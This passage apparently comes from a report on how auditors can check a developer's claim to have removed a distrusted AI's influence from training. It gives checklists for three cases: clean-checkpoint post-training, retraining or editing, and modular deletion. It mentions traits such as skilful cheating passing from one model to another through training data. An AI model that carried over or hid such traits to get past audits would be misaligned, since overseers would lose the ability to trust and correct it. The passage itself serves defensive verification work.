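Traits are especially hard to test with small models, which may never acquire them. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with full fine-tuning, whether a preference transferred depended on the number of examples. A model trained on a hundredth of the data sees a hundredth of the AI's documents, which might be too few. Training the 2-billion-parameter model on all 20 trillion tokens would avoid this and cost about $610,000 a run, but the model might still be too weak to show a trait such as skilful cheating. Pairs of small models give the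 most convincing evidence for smooth quantities, such as how well a model predicts the AI's text, and the least convincing for rare behaviour in difficult tasks.

### A checklist for each case

In Case A, an auditor could reasonably accept a claim that the developer repeated post-training from a clean checkpoint, given the following:

- a hash of the checkpoint, published before the distrusted AI's data arrived, and the pretraining records that show it was clean
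- a list of the new fine-tuning data, with the author of each set, and reruns of a few random stretches
- the name of every model that wrote, graded or selected material for reinforcement learning
- trait audits of the old and new models, with the clean checkpoint put through a short, trusted round of fine-tuning for comparison.

In Case B, the evidence depends on what the developer did. If it retrained from scratch, the auditor should ask for:

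- a seed derived from the hashes of the retained documents, and starting weights that match it
- checkpoint hashes published during the run, the memory test on all of them, and reruns of random stretches
- a search of the retained data for the AI's known output, including reworded samples
- a final hash that matches the model in use.

If the developer edited the contaminated model instead, the auditor should reject any claim that the influence is gone. The auditor could accept the narrower claim that a named trait has fallen to the level predicted for a clean model. For that, the developer would need to have recorded its prediction from small matched pairs before the test, and the result would need to hold after compression, rewording, translation and relearning.

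In Case C, the auditor has to establish that the AI's text never reached the shared weights. It should ask for:

- random updates repeated with the AI's text masked, which should leave the shared weights exactly as recorded
- an estimate of how much of the AI's text lacked a label, from a hand-checked sample
- records showing that the module was off throughout post-training, or that the developer repeated post-training without it
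- small models trained without the AI's text, to compare with small modular models after deletion.

The deletion is approximate if the masked updates give different shared weights or if much of the AI's text had no label. In either case, the auditor should treat the model like an edited model in Case B.
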